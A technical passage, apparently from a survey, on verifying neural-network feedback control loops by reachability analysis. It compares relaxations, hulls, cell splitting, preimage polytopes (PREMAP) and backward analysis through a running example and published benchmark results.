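The outcome depends on which side the unsafe set lies. A lies above a threshold, so only the highest linked state matters. The controller multiplies z by −2, so the highest next state comes from the lowest z. The lowest z is on the lower edge of the triangle, which is ReLU itself, so the triangle adds no error for A. All the error is at the upper edge, which determines the lowest next state and therefore the result for B. With an output weight of +2, the upper edge would determine the result for A and the lower edge the result for B. In a larger network, weights of both signs usually make both edges matter.

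Using a convex relation also limits how precise the result can be. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the initial set, the unsafe set and Ĝₜ are all convex, so is the set of starts flagged at step t. The unsafe starts for A form one interval, which a convex relation can match. Those for B lie at both ends of [−1, 1], so even the tightest convex relation that keeps them all must flag the whole interval. To flag fewer starts for B, the analyst has to split the problem, keep some neurons exact or use a curved relation.

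### A tight reachable set can still flag every start

Fast verifiers replace ReLU's lower edge with a single straight line. Li and colleagues describe a version in which this line is αx, and the user or the tool may choose any slope α from 0 to 1. In the running example, the highest next state then becomes (1 − 2α)x, and the lowest remains −1.

| Slope α | States linked to x | Enclosure of the reachable set | Starts flagged for A |
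|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, x] | [−1, 1] | [−0.25, 1] |
| 0.5 | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−1, −x] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0.25] |

The true reachable set is [−1, 0]. Verifiers often tune the slope to make a bound as tight as possible. Here α = 0.5 gives the tightest enclosure, which equals the reachable set, but it flags every start because it links all of them to the same states. Slopes 0 and 1 give looser enclosures but flag fewer starts. Both of their flagged sets contain every unsafe start, so their overlap does too. That overlap is [−0.25, 0.25], which is exactly the set of unsafe starts.

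For B, a curved relation works better. Wang and colleagues use Taylor models, each of which consists of a polynomial in the starting state and an interval that covers the remaining error. For starts in [−1, 1], −|x| lies between −x² − 0.25 and −x², so the polynomial −x² − 0.125 with an error of ±0.125 is a valid model. For B, this model flags the starts with |x| of at least about 0.67. They form two intervals with a total length of 0.66, compared with the true 0.6. For A, the model flags [−0.5, 0.5], which is twice the true length and a worse result than the triangle gives.

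### Two tests for any reduction

The containment result leads to two tests for a reduction. The first is whether Ĝₜ still contains all real pairs after the reduction. The second is whether an analyst can still trace an unsafe state back to particular starts.

| Reduction | Keeps every behaviour | Keeps the link to the start | Resulting set of unsafe starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron relaxation | yes | yes, if the bounds are functions of the start | outer approximation |
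| Convex or interval hull at each step | yes | no | nothing or the whole initial set |
| Order reduction of zonotopes | yes | in part | outer approximation |
| Simpler controller with a proven error bound | yes | yes | outer approximation |
| Simpler controller without one | no | yes | may miss unsafe starts and include safe ones |
| Dropping unlikely branches | no | yes | inner approximation, if the rest is exact |
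| Sampling | no | yes | isolated points of the true set |

Wang and colleagues divide tools much as the second test does. Tools for *range over-approximation* compute only where the system can be, while tools for *functional over-approximation* describe the later state as a function of the starting state. They put NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and RINO in the first group, and Verisig 2.0 and their own POLAR-Express in the second. Functional methods can handle larger initial sets and longer horizons, but polynomials in many variables take a lot of computation. The grouping describes how the tools normally work, but NNV, for example, also has the exact star scheme, which keeps the link between starting and later states.

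A tool may also keep the link between state and control within a step but lose the link to the starting state. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, bound the control with linear functions of the measured state, which avoids pairing every state with every control input. Combined with splitting the initial set, this made their reachable sets five times less conservative than an earlier method's, in 150 times less computing time. But they lose the link to the starting state because after each step they enclose the next states in a new box or polytope and continue from there.

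A convex hull is the smallest convex set around the pieces, and an interval hull is the smallest box around them with sides parallel to the axes. Both keep all the states but add some that were not in the pieces, which the next step treats as real. Manganaris and colleagues blame this *wrapping effect* for the rapidly growing errors of methods that simply alternate between a network tool and a plant tool. For example, if a square's sides are parallel to the axes and the plant turns it by 45 degrees, its interval hull has twice the square's area. If that happens at each of ten steps, the final box has 1,024 times the area of the true set.

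Each relaxed neuron adds a generator to a zonotope. To limit the number of generators, order reduction replaces some of them with the sides of a box that encloses their combined effect. Suppose the later state is 0.5α + 0.2β₁ + 0.1β₂, where α is the start and β₁ and β₂ are error weights, all between −1 and 1. If states from 0.5 upwards are unsafe, the analysis flags the starts from 0.4 upwards. Merging the two error terms into 0.3β flags the same starts. Merging all three terms into 0.8β gives the same reachable set, [−0.8, 0.8], but flags every start. Tools often merge the shortest generators first. In a stable loop, differences between starts fade over time, so the generators that represent the start can be among the shortest.

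*Simpler controllers.* In the running example, the least-squares straight-line fit to the controller is u = −x − 0.5, which sends every start to −0.5. That state lies in neither A nor B, so an analysis using the fitted line finds no unsafe starts. The line can also raise false alarms. If the states at or below −0.4 were unsafe, the analysis would flag every start, although those with |x| below 0.4 are safe. The fitted control differs from the real one by at most 0.5. Adding this error band links every start to [−1, 0], so the analysis flags every start for both A and B. It then misses no unsafe starts, but the result is useless because it rules nothing out. Fitting separate lines for negative and positive starts would match the controller exactly.

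ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, use local fits of this kind for an aircraft that taxis using camera images. They divide the plane's position and heading into cells, fit a linear model to the controller around each cell, and add the largest differences between the model and the network as an error band. The plane may leave a cell during a time step, so they use simulations to estimate where it can go, enlarge that region by a margin, and compute the reachable set. If the computed set extends beyond the region, they enlarge the region and repeat. They record in a graph which cells can follow which, and search it backwards from the unsafe cells to find all the cells that may lead to them.

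The first test depends on the error band, which must hold throughout each region and not just at sampled points. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues can check this with verifiers for isolated networks, though they found some of the checks difficult for existing tools. They also replace the camera with a network that generates images from the plane's position and heading. This image generator has no proven error bound, so the analysis can miss starts that are unsafe only because real images differ from the generated ones.

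An exact star analysis can save time by dropping branches estimated to be unlikely. In the running example, if positive starts are rare and the analyst drops their branch, the analysis finds [−1, −0.7] for B and misses [0.7, 1], half of the unsafe set. The analyst can easily repair this by flagging every start that the dropped star came from, since the star's constraints still identify them. The flagged set is then [−1, −0.7] together with [0, 1], which contains every unsafe start.

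*Sampling.* Each simulated failure is a real pair, so it raises no false alarms, but it shows nothing about the starts between the samples.

### The emergency-braking study

The 2019 study by Tran and colleagues compares an exact analysis with a hull on the same system, a car approaching a stationary vehicle. A neural network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, trained over 1,000 simulated episodes, sets the brakes 15 times a second. In one test run, the network took over when the car was 97.3 metres from the vehicle and travelling at 25.6 metres per second, and the car stopped 1.9 metres short.

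For the comparison, the initial set covers distances from 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds from 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. The exact scheme passes every star on to the next step. The approximate scheme computes each step in the same way, but then encloses all the resulting stars in an interval hull and starts the next step from that single box.

| Time steps | Exact scheme (seconds) | Interval hull (seconds) |
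|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 32 | 21 |
| 20 | 163 | 43 |
| 30 | 400 | 64 |
| 40 | 532 | 83 |
| 50 | 831 | 104 |

The hull scheme takes about two seconds for every step because it always starts from one box. The study measures error by comparing the upper and lower bounds of each variable with the exact ones. This error was almost zero for the first 45 steps and very small for the last five.

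A simplified calculation suggests why the bounds stay so tight. If the car kept a constant speed, the greatest distance at every step would belong to the car that started farthest away and drove slowest. Each box contains that combination, so its bounds would be exact. The box would also contain impossible combinations, such as the greatest distance with the highest speed. After 50 steps, the true set would be a slanted parallelogram, and the box around it would have three times its area. The study's error measure would still be zero, because it is calculated for each variable separately. The real car brakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

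The hull loses the link to the starting states no matter how tight its bounds are. Each new box has its own weights, one for distance and one for speed, which replace the initial weights that link every star to its starts in the exact scheme. If a later box overlaps the unsafe set, the analyst cannot tell whether the overlap comes from the fast starts, the distant ones or none at all. Likewise, in the running example, the hull of the two pieces after one step is [−1, 0], which is exactly the reachable set, but it flags every start for both A and B.

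The loss did not matter for this initial set, because the verdict was "safe". Tran and colleagues require the time to collision to stay longer than a full braking manoeuvre would take. They took separate ranges for distance, speed and acceleration, combined their worst-case values, and compared the result with the braking time at the highest speed in the range. The car passed this strict check for 60 steps. The check also does not track which start each reached state came from, so even exact reachable sets would not have shown which starts failed it.

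### The search for the highest safe speed

Tran and colleagues looked for the highest safe starting speed by raising the upper speed limit in small steps of δ until the verdict became "uncertain". They stated that this maximum was accurate to within ±δ.

Let v be the last upper limit that the verifier passed. If the verifier is sound, every start up to v is safe, so the true threshold is at least v. The threshold is guaranteed to be at most v + δ only if the verifier is also exact, so that "uncertain" at v + δ means that an unsafe start exists. Otherwise the true threshold may be far higher.

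The running example with unsafe set B shows how large the error can be. The starts range from 0 to a limit b, which increases in steps of 0.1. An exact verifier passes b = 0.6 and stops at 0.7, the true threshold. Plain interval arithmetic encloses the next state in [−2b, b], so it passes b = 0.3 but not b = 0.4, where the enclosure reaches −0.8. By the stated rule, the threshold would be 0.3 with an error of at most 0.1, but the actual error is 0.4.

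The braking check is not exact either, because it combines separate ranges. It verified speeds up to 4 metres per second for starting distances of 10 to 20 metres, 15 for 50 to 60 metres, and 26 for 90 to 100 metres. By the study's formula, a car that brakes fully at v metres per second stops within v²/25 metres, so from 10 metres away it could avoid a collision at up to 15.8 metres per second, nearly four times the verified speed. Between these two speeds, the learned controller may brake too weakly or the check may be too coarse, and the search cannot show which.

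A second experiment in the same study, on four cruise controllers in a different set-up, shows that the verifier can return "uncertain" for starts far from any failure found in simulation. For the largest controller, it returned "safe" if the front car started at least 100 metres along the road, and "uncertain" if it started between 90 and 100 metres. Tran and colleagues' random simulations found no failures for starts between 70 and 110 metres, but found some for every controller between 65 and 70. Simulation can miss failures, so the true threshold for the largest controller may lie anywhere from the highest failing position they found up to 100 metres, and not necessarily in the 90 to 100 metre step where the verifier first returned "uncertain".

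The search therefore gives an inner approximation of the safe starts. The speeds it has not verified, up to the highest speed under consideration, form an outer approximation of the unsafe starts. This outer approximation may also include safe speeds above the first unsafe one, because the search stops before reaching them.

### Reductions from 2025 and 2026

To run faster, some recent methods give up any guarantee of passing the first test. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) train a second neural network to predict a car's reachable set, using a million examples computed by NNV. Each step takes 0.1 seconds instead of 10. In tests with one car, the predicted range of positions covered 98.6% of NNV's range after one step and 95.1% after five. NNV's range is usually larger than the true one, so the missing part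 may contain no states the car can reach, but this isn't guaranteed.

In all 100 of those tests, the network and NNV gave the same result on whether the car was safe, but they could still differ in up to about 3% of cases. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete coverage could lead to wrong safety judgments. Their method also fails the second test, because the network outputs only ranges. It may help a car choose quickly between manoeuvres, but it cannot show that the analysis has found every unsafe start.

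*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines simulation, which can miss unsafe starts, with a sound verifier. The procedure divides the initial set into cells and simulates many starts in each one, which finds most failing trajectories. If any start fails, the procedure marks its whole cell as unsafe. The other cells count as safe only if they pass the verifier, so the cells not verified as safe together contain every unsafe start. As in the taxiing study, a learned model replaces the camera, so the guarantee covers only the images that this model can produce.

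Other researchers have recently tried to keep the link for longer. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish *concrete* reachability, which replaces the reachable set with a box at every step, from *symbolic* reachability, which carries linear bounds in the starting state and the disturbances across the steps. Both keep every behaviour, but only the symbolic version keeps the link. Their tool, CLIPPER, uses the concrete version by default and the symbolic one to tighten the bounds at steps where a check fails. The symbolic version still needs the boxes first, because they determine the range over which each linear bound must hold.

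CLIPPER computed results for 10 of 12 competition problems, more than any of the five tools in the comparison. In four of those ten, the safety or goal requirement does not hold, and CLIPPER returns a sequence of boxes that contains the reachable states but does not show which starts lead to the violation. The linear bounds could partly identify these starts, since each bound links a start to a range of later states, but an analyst would have to extract that information separately.

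A method can keep the link over only part of the horizon. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes an analysis that encodes k steps together before it computes a box. The link then reaches back k steps, so it reaches the start only if the block begins at step 0. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) includes the extreme case, *one-shot* reachability, which treats the full horizon as a single calculation. This avoids the error from enclosing the set at each step but makes the calculation much larger.

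Zhang and Xu's 2026 method, which lets the user cap the number of neurons kept exact, passes both tests. It ranks the neurons of all layers and time steps by the area of their triangles and keeps those with the largest triangles exact, up to the cap. A user can raise the cap until the flagged set is small enough or the computation becomes too slow.

The ranking ignores the unsafe set. In the running example, relaxing the triangle, which has an area of 0.5, is harmless for A but ruins the result for B. A ranking based on how far each neuron could move a safe start towards the unsafe set might make better use of the cap, though it would have to be recomputed for every unsafe set.

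*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) avoids boxes, zonotopes and similar shapes because their errors can prevent a safe system from being verified. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, which computes a value for each state whose sign shows whether a trajectory from there can reach the unsafe set. The method passes the second test because each result applies to a specific starting state. However, solvers usually compute the values on a grid, so passing the first test requires a proven bound on the error between grid points.

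Designers can also simplify the controller itself before anyone uses it. Kresse and colleagues describe work that trains controllers to give one constant output in each cell of a finite partition. The analysis then needs no relaxation of the network, because the simplified controller is the one that runs, though the plant may still need an enclosure. If an analyst instead rounds the states of an existing controller only in the analysis, the controller analyzed is a substitute for the one that runs, so the analysis needs an error bound.

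## Splitting the initial set until each part is decided

A tool that encloses only the reachable set flags either every starting state or none. The analyst can work around this by running the tool separately on small groups of starting states, because each enclosure then comes from a known group.

### Safe, unsafe and undecided cells

The analyst divides the initial set into *cells*, usually boxes. For each cell, the tool computes an outer approximation of the states that the loop can reach at every step up to the horizon. This sequence of sets is the cell's *bound*, and it determines the cell's label:

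- *safe* if the bound misses the unsafe set at every step
- *unsafe* if the whole bound lies inside the unsafe set at some step
- *undecided* in all other cases

The analyst then splits the undecided cells and repeats the analysis on the parts.

The first two labels are reliable because the bound contains every state that the loop reaches from the cell. If the bound never touches the unsafe set, no start in the cell is unsafe. If the whole bound is inside the unsafe set at step 7, every start in the cell leads to an unsafe state at that step. Therefore, whenever the analyst stops splitting, the unsafe cells form an inner approximation of the unsafe start set, and the unsafe and undecided cells together form an outer one.

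The test labels a cell "unsafe" only if there is a single time step at which every trajectory from the cell is in the unsafe set. Suppose half the starting states in a cell lead to the unsafe set only at step 3 and the other half only at step 4. All of them are unsafe, but the cell stays undecided until a split separates the two halves.

### The procedure on the running example

Unsafe set B contains every state at or below −0.7, so the unsafe starts are [−1, −0.7] and [0.7, 1], with a total length of 0.6. We begin with four cells of width 0.5. Zero lies on the edge between two cells, so the neuron has a single mode within each cell and its linear relaxation is exact. The cell [0.5, 1] leads to [−1, −0.5], which lies partly in B, so it is undecided. The cell [0, 0.5] leads to [−0.5, 0], which misses B, so it is safe. The two negative cells have the same output bounds as their mirror images.

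| Cell width | Inner length | Outer length | Undecided length | Undecided cell on the positive side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | [0.5, 1] |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | [0.5, 0.75] |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | [0.625, 0.75] |
| 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | [0.6875, 0.75] |
| 0.03125 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | [0.6875, 0.71875] |

Each halving improves either the inner length or the outer length, depending on which side of 0.7 the new cut falls. The undecided length halves every time, because exactly one cell on each side of zero contains the threshold. Repeated halving never produces a cut at exactly 0.7, so some length always remains undecided and the analyst must choose a minimum cell width at which to stop.

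Each round splits two undecided cells into four new ones, so the whole table takes 20 cell analyses. A uniform grid of cells at the final width would take 64.

The procedure also works with cruder bounds. Plain interval arithmetic flagged every start for B on the undivided initial set. With cells of width 0.03125, it gives an inner length of 0.53125 and an outer length of 0.65625. The undecided region is then twice as long as in the last row of the table, and halving the cells once more would reduce it to roughly the same length.

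### When the undecided region shrinks to nothing

The volume of the undecided region tends to zero if two conditions hold. First, the bounds tighten as the cells shrink, so that every state in a cell's bound comes arbitrarily close to the states reachable from that cell. Second, the starting states whose trajectories touch the boundary of the unsafe set without ever entering its interior have zero volume.

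To see why, let e be the largest distance, over all cells and steps, between a state in a cell's bound and the real state reached from any start in that cell. If a trajectory always stays more than e away from the unsafe set, the cell it started in is labelled safe. If it is more than e deep inside the unsafe set at some step, the cell is labelled unsafe. An undecided cell can therefore contain only starts that fit neither description. As e tends to zero, the only starts left are those whose trajectories touch the unsafe set's boundary without entering its interior, and by the second condition the set of these starts has no volume.

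Meeting the first condition takes more computation over long horizons, because errors such as the wrapping effect can grow at every step and the cells must be narrower to compensate.

The first condition fails if part of the error does not depend on cell size. Suppose the analysis of the running example adds a fixed band of ±0.1 to every next state. It can then prove a start safe for B only if |x| is below 0.6, and unsafe only if |x| is at least 0.8. The starts in between, which have a total length of 0.4, stay undecided however small the cells are. An error band around a simplified controller has this effect unless the analyst refits the controller in the smaller cells.

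If the ±0.1 is a real disturbance and one unsafe trajectory is enough to make a start unsafe, then the starts between 0.6 and 0.8 are unsafe. The cell test cannot confirm this, because it requires every trajectory from the cell to be unsafe. A simulation with a well-chosen disturbance can show that individual starts are unsafe.

The second condition can fail because a ReLU network's output can be constant over a range of inputs. Suppose the next state equals the control input, −2 ReLU(x), and every state from zero upwards is unsafe. All starting states from −1 to 0 then lead exactly to zero, the boundary of the unsafe set. A bound with any slack also includes states just below zero, so it never fits inside the unsafe set, and half the initial set stays undecided. A controller whose output stays at its upper or lower limit over a region of states can cause the same problem.

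Controllers that choose among a few fixed commands need a separate check. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studies an aircraft controller that picks one of five turn rates every second. Two almost identical states can lead to different turns, so the bound for a cell that straddles such a switch stays wide however small the cell is. The undecided volume still tends to zero as the cells shrink if the initial states that lead exactly to a switch have zero volume.

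### How the number of cells grows

Halving every side of the initial set six times gives 64 cells in one dimension, 4,096 in two, about 17 million in four and about 69 billion in six.

Undecided cells cluster along the boundary of the unsafe start set, so splitting only these cells reduces the cell count to roughly that of a grid with one fewer dimension. If the boundary is flat and parallel to a side of the box, the finest level has 64 undecided cells in two dimensions, about 262,000 in four and about a billion in six. A slanted or curved boundary crosses more cells.

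The grid needs one dimension for each quantity that varies between starts, and there may be fewer of these than state variables. Clavière and colleagues describe the encounter between two aircraft with five variables. They fix both speeds and start each encounter when the other aircraft comes within sensor range, 8,000 feet away. Only its position on the circle at that range and its heading then vary, so a two-dimensional grid covers all the starts. An airplane model that Akinwande and colleagues use as a benchmark has 12 state variables, six of which vary at the start. A grid with 64 cells per side would then need 69 billion cells.

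### Branch and bound

Branch-and-bound verifiers automate the choice of what to split. They keep a list of open subproblems, compute a bound for one of them, and either close it or replace it with smaller parts. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) justifies the splitting by proving that if the parts exactly cover a subproblem, the subproblem has a counterexample if and only if at least one part has one. By the same reasoning, splitting a region loses none of its unsafe starting states, because each of them lies in at least one of the parts.

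A verifier can split inputs or neurons. An input split divides the region of starting states, as in the running example. A neuron split separates the starting states by the mode of one neuron, which removes that neuron's relaxation error in both parts.

Neuron splitting terminates if both the network and the plant are piecewise linear. Once the search has fixed the mode of every neuron at every time step, the parts are the same pieces the exact star method produces. Branch and bound often needs less computation because it stops splitting a part as soon as a relaxed bound decides it, but the worst case is still exponential.

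Input splitting suits problems with few inputs. For an image with hundreds of pixels, no realistic number of cuts makes the cells small in every dimension, so verifiers of image classifiers split neurons instead.

*Counterexample-guided refinement* uses a failed proof to decide where to split. When a bound is too loose to prove safety, the verifier finds the input at which the relaxed network violates the requirement most, then runs the real network on it. If the real network also violates the requirement, the counterexample is real; otherwise it is spurious, and the verifier can look for the neurons whose relaxation caused it.

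*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives an example with two neurons that affect the output equally. The first neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18, and the second's from −4 to 4. At the spurious counterexample, the first neuron's input is 8 and its relaxation is off by 1, while the second's input is 0 and its relaxation is off by 2. Splitting the second neuron therefore removes more of the error that blocked the proof, but a rule that splits the neuron with the widest range would choose the first.

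Their results on image classifiers are mixed. Compared with a standard rule, their method reduced the average number of splits from 1,699 to 8 on a deep network, but increased it from 33,533 to 52,884 on a wide one. On the wide network it needed no more splits than the standard rule in 83% of the problems, so a few hard cases raised the average.

### Changing the search so that it lists every unsafe start

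The algorithms by Li and colleagues and in CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues' closed-loop verifier, stop at the first real counterexample. To find the whole unsafe start set, a search has to record each counterexample and continue, both in the other undecided parts and in the rest of the part that contains it.

The search also needs the test for wholly unsafe cells, which an ordinary verifier does not use. Without it, the search keeps splitting cells in which every start fails, and no cell enters the inner approximation. In the running example, reaching a width of 0.03125 would take 48 cell analyses instead of 20. The search would end with an outer approximation of length 0.625 and a list of failing points whose total length is zero.

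The search can simulate some starting states in a cell before computing a bound. If one fails and another stays safe, the cell contains both unsafe and safe states, so the search can split it without computing the bound.

An ordinary verifier chooses splits to improve the worst value of a bound, because a proof of safety depends on that value. A search for all unsafe starting states should instead choose the split that removes the most undecided volume, even if the worst value stays the same.

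### Splitting trajectories partway through

CLIPPER, published in September 2026, can split the state at any time step. For example, if a vehicle's speed at step 15 lies between 1 and 3, one part can contain the trajectories with a speed of at most 2 at that step, and the other the rest. Each part has a smaller range of states from step 15 onwards, which allows tighter relaxations of the controller and the plant. CLIPPER estimates how strongly the final bound depends on each state variable and each neuron, and splits the one with the greatest estimated influence at the middle of its range.

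For a nonlinear plant, it encloses each curved term between two surfaces made of flat pieces over a grid, then simplifies this enclosure to a single pair of planes for each part. Splitting a part along a grid line gives each side its own pair, which can be tighter, but repeated splitting can at best recover the original enclosure. Only a finer grid can reduce any gap between that enclosure and the true curve, so the first convergence condition fails on a fixed grid.

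Akinwande and colleagues compared splits at any step with splits of the initial state only, allowing 96 parts in both cases.

| Benchmark | Final volume, splits at any step | Final volume, initial splits only | Time, splits at any step | Time, initial splits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle (a simple car model) | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 108 s | 86 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 s | 2,272 s |

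Allowing splits at any step made the final reachable set 1.4 times smaller for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control, but the computation took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. The comparison fixes the number of parts, so it does not show which method is better for a given computation time.

Splits at later steps are less useful for finding unsafe starts. In the running example, splitting the step 1 states at −0.7 gives the part [−1, −0.7], which lies wholly in B. Starts at both ends of the initial set lead to this part, but the part alone does not show which starts they are. In a larger system, such a part may contain only states that the loop never reaches, because the boxes at later steps are outer approximations. A wholly unsafe part at a later step therefore does not prove that any start is unsafe. Later splits can still prove an initial cell safe if every part of its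 trajectories is safe.

CLIPPER computed results for 10 of the 12 competition instances. It proved that the requirement holds in six of them, and the requirement fails in the remaining four. The other two instances, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft, are still open, and none of the five other tools settled them either.

CLIPPER's running times ranged from 0.1 seconds to 865 seconds. The longest was for a robot that steers around an obstacle, which another tool, CORA, handled in 265 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's advantage to the shape of the sets. CLIPPER returns boxes, which fit loosely around the set of possible positions when it rotates (the wrapping effect), so CLIPPER has to split more often.

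CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split in these instances. Most of the error came from the plant. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but in the first pass only seven of them had inputs that could take both signs. For systems like this, fixing the mode of every neuron would leave most of the error.

In the largest experiment, a car brakes for a stopped obstacle using camera images, which a neural network generates from the distance. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the car's distance and speed into a 100 by 100 grid. They left 3,868 cells undecided because they found neither a failing simulation nor a proof of safety. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe and left 2,752 undecided, more than a quarter of the grid. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining cells to need neuron splits, because the image generator and the controller together form a large network.

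One failed simulation is enough to show that a cell in this grid is not entirely safe. Such cells may also contain safe starting states, so they do not form an inner approximation of the unsafe set.

### Polytopes inside and around the offending inputs

The methods above give each cell a single label. A linear bound can do better because it can divide the cell along a line. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses such bounds to approximate the *preimage* of a set of outputs, meaning all the inputs that a network maps into that set. If the set contains the forbidden outputs, its preimage contains the inputs that produce them.

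Linear inequalities define the output set. The method rewrites each one as g(x) ≥ 0, where x is the network's input, and finds a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on g over each cell. Wherever the lower bound is at least zero, g is too, so the inputs in the cell where all the lower bounds are at least zero form a polytope inside the preimage. Wherever an upper bound is negative, g is too, so the inputs in the cell where all the upper bounds are at least zero form a polytope that contains every point of the preimage in that cell. The union of the inner polytopes over all cells is an inner approximation of the preimage, and the union of the outer polytopes is an outer approximation.

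For unsafe set B in the running example, the condition −|x| ≤ −0.7 becomes g(x) = |x| − 0.7 ≥ 0. On the cell [0, 1], g is exactly x − 0.7, so the lower and upper functions coincide and both polytopes are [0.7, 1]. On [−1, 0], both are [−1, −0.7]. Two cells therefore give the exact set, whereas labelling whole cells left a total length of 0.0625 undecided even with cells of width 0.03125.

Polytopes can give a useful inner approximation even before the first split. With the adjustable slope α from the earlier relaxation, the next state on [−1, 1] is at most (1 − 2α)x. If α is 0, every start at or below −0.7 is certainly unsafe, which gives the inner polytope [−1, −0.7]. If α is 1, the inner polytope is [0.7, 1]. The slope 0.5, which gave the tightest enclosure of the reachable set, gives no inner polytope. PREMAP chooses slopes that maximise the estimated volume of the inner polytope, so it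 would choose 0 or 1 here. The outer polytope is still the whole interval, and shrinking it requires a split.

The method next splits the cell with the largest estimated gap between its polytope and the true preimage. It estimates these gaps from sampled points, but the polytopes remain correct even if an estimate is wrong, because sampling only guides the search. To choose which input to split along, the method tries each one and compares the resulting polytopes.

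Early inner polytopes are often empty, so comparing their volumes gives no guidance. PREMAP therefore also measures how close the sampled points are to meeting the linear conditions. On three control tasks, this reduced the number of inner polytopes by 44% and computing time by 51% on average, compared with the volume-based rule in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023).

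### What PREMAP guarantees and how much it covers

Zhang and colleagues prove a completeness result for questions about proportions, such as whether at least 90% of the inputs in a region lead to a given set of outputs. For piecewise-linear networks, their algorithm always reaches a correct answer if it splits neurons and runs long enough. The proof uses the fact that the inner and outer polytopes coincide once every neuron's mode is fixed. If the algorithm runs to that point, it finds the exact set of offending inputs as well as the proportion.

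For input splitting, they prove only that a positive answer is correct. The algorithm may reach its iteration limit without an answer.

Their main experiments on control tasks use input splitting. They measure coverage as the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage, which they estimate by sampling. The search stopped when the inner approximation reached a coverage of 0.75 or the outer one came down to 1.25. These are the results for the largest input regions tested:

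| Task | Inner polytopes | Inner coverage | Time | Outer polytopes | Outer coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart (4 inputs) | 66 | 0.755 | 31 s | 22 | 1.246 | 11 s |
| Landing a spacecraft (8 inputs) | 97 | 0.751 | 76 s | 90 | 1.249 | 72 s |
| Rejoining a lead aircraft (8 inputs) | 677 | 0.750 | 590 s | 43 | 1.244 | 42 s |

The coverage figures mostly reflect the stopping targets, so the computation needed to reach those targets is more informative. At these targets, the undecided region is about half as large as the true preimage. Narrowing it can take a lot of computation. For the aircraft task, the number of polytopes rises sharply as the target approaches 1.

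PREMAP could be compared with an exact method only on smaller networks. On nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 21 hidden neurons each, the exact method took 6,363 seconds on average and produced 131 polytopes. PREMAP reached an inner coverage of 0.908 with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds, and an outer coverage of 1.041 with one polytope in about a second.

Neuron splitting has the completeness guarantee, but it needed far more polytopes than input splitting on the control tasks. For a small region of the pole-balancing task, input splitting reached the target with 3 polytopes, while neuron splitting needed 106. For the aircraft task, input splitting needed 2 and neuron splitting 226. One cut through the inputs can fix the modes of many neurons, whereas a neuron split is only guaranteed to fix one. However, more polytopes did not always mean more time. On the landing task, neuron splitting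 produced 134 polytopes in 14 seconds, while input splitting produced 36 in 35 seconds.

Each of these experiments concerns a single decision, such as whether the controller pushes the cart to the left. If the plant is linear, the method can be extended to a closed loop. An analyst would apply it to the chained network described earlier, which contains t copies of the controller and the plant, and use the unsafe set as the output set. The union of the results for every t up to the horizon then approximates the set of unsafe starting states.

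## Working backwards from the unsafe set

PREMAP works from a network's forbidden outputs back to its inputs. Backward reachability analysis applies the same idea to the closed loop. It starts from the unsafe set and computes, step by step, which states lead to it. Any of these states could be a starting state, so the analyst only has to intersect them with the initial set, and can reuse them for any other initial set.

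*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz et al., 2022) compares forward and backward analysis on a robot driving towards a square obstacle. The robot's neural network steers it above the obstacle from some starting states and below it from others. A forward tool that keeps one convex set per step has to enclose both routes, and therefore the space between them, where the obstacle is. The forward analysis took 0.5 seconds and could not certify the system. The backward analysis took 2.0 seconds and proved it safe, because all the states that lead to the obstacle lie close to it. Splitting the initial set would help the forward tool only if a cut closely followed the boundary between the two groups of starting states.

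In a second version of the robot, the network outputs a heading between 0 and 2π, and the backward sets extend to the right of the obstacle. The robot should drive right there, which means a heading near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so somewhere in between it equals π, which sends the robot left into the obstacle. The initial set is on the other side of the obstacle, so the analysis still returns "safe", but it also reveals this flaw outside the initial set.

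### A network has no inverse

For systems without a neural network, switching from forward to backward analysis is often just a change of variables. Everett and colleagues explain why this fails for neural networks. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so a zero output could have come from any of them. The weight matrices may also map many inputs to the same output. In the running example, a control input of 0 could have come from any state at or below zero.

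Most methods therefore analyse the network only forwards. They choose a region of candidate states, called the *domain*, bound the network's behaviour over it with ordinary forward tools, and keep the candidates whose next state could lie in the target. The exact hybrid-zonotope method also avoids inverting the network. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) extends it to nonlinear plants, for which it gives an outer approximation. Rounding the state to a finite grid also makes a backward search possible, but it changes the controller.

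### Starts that may fail and starts that must

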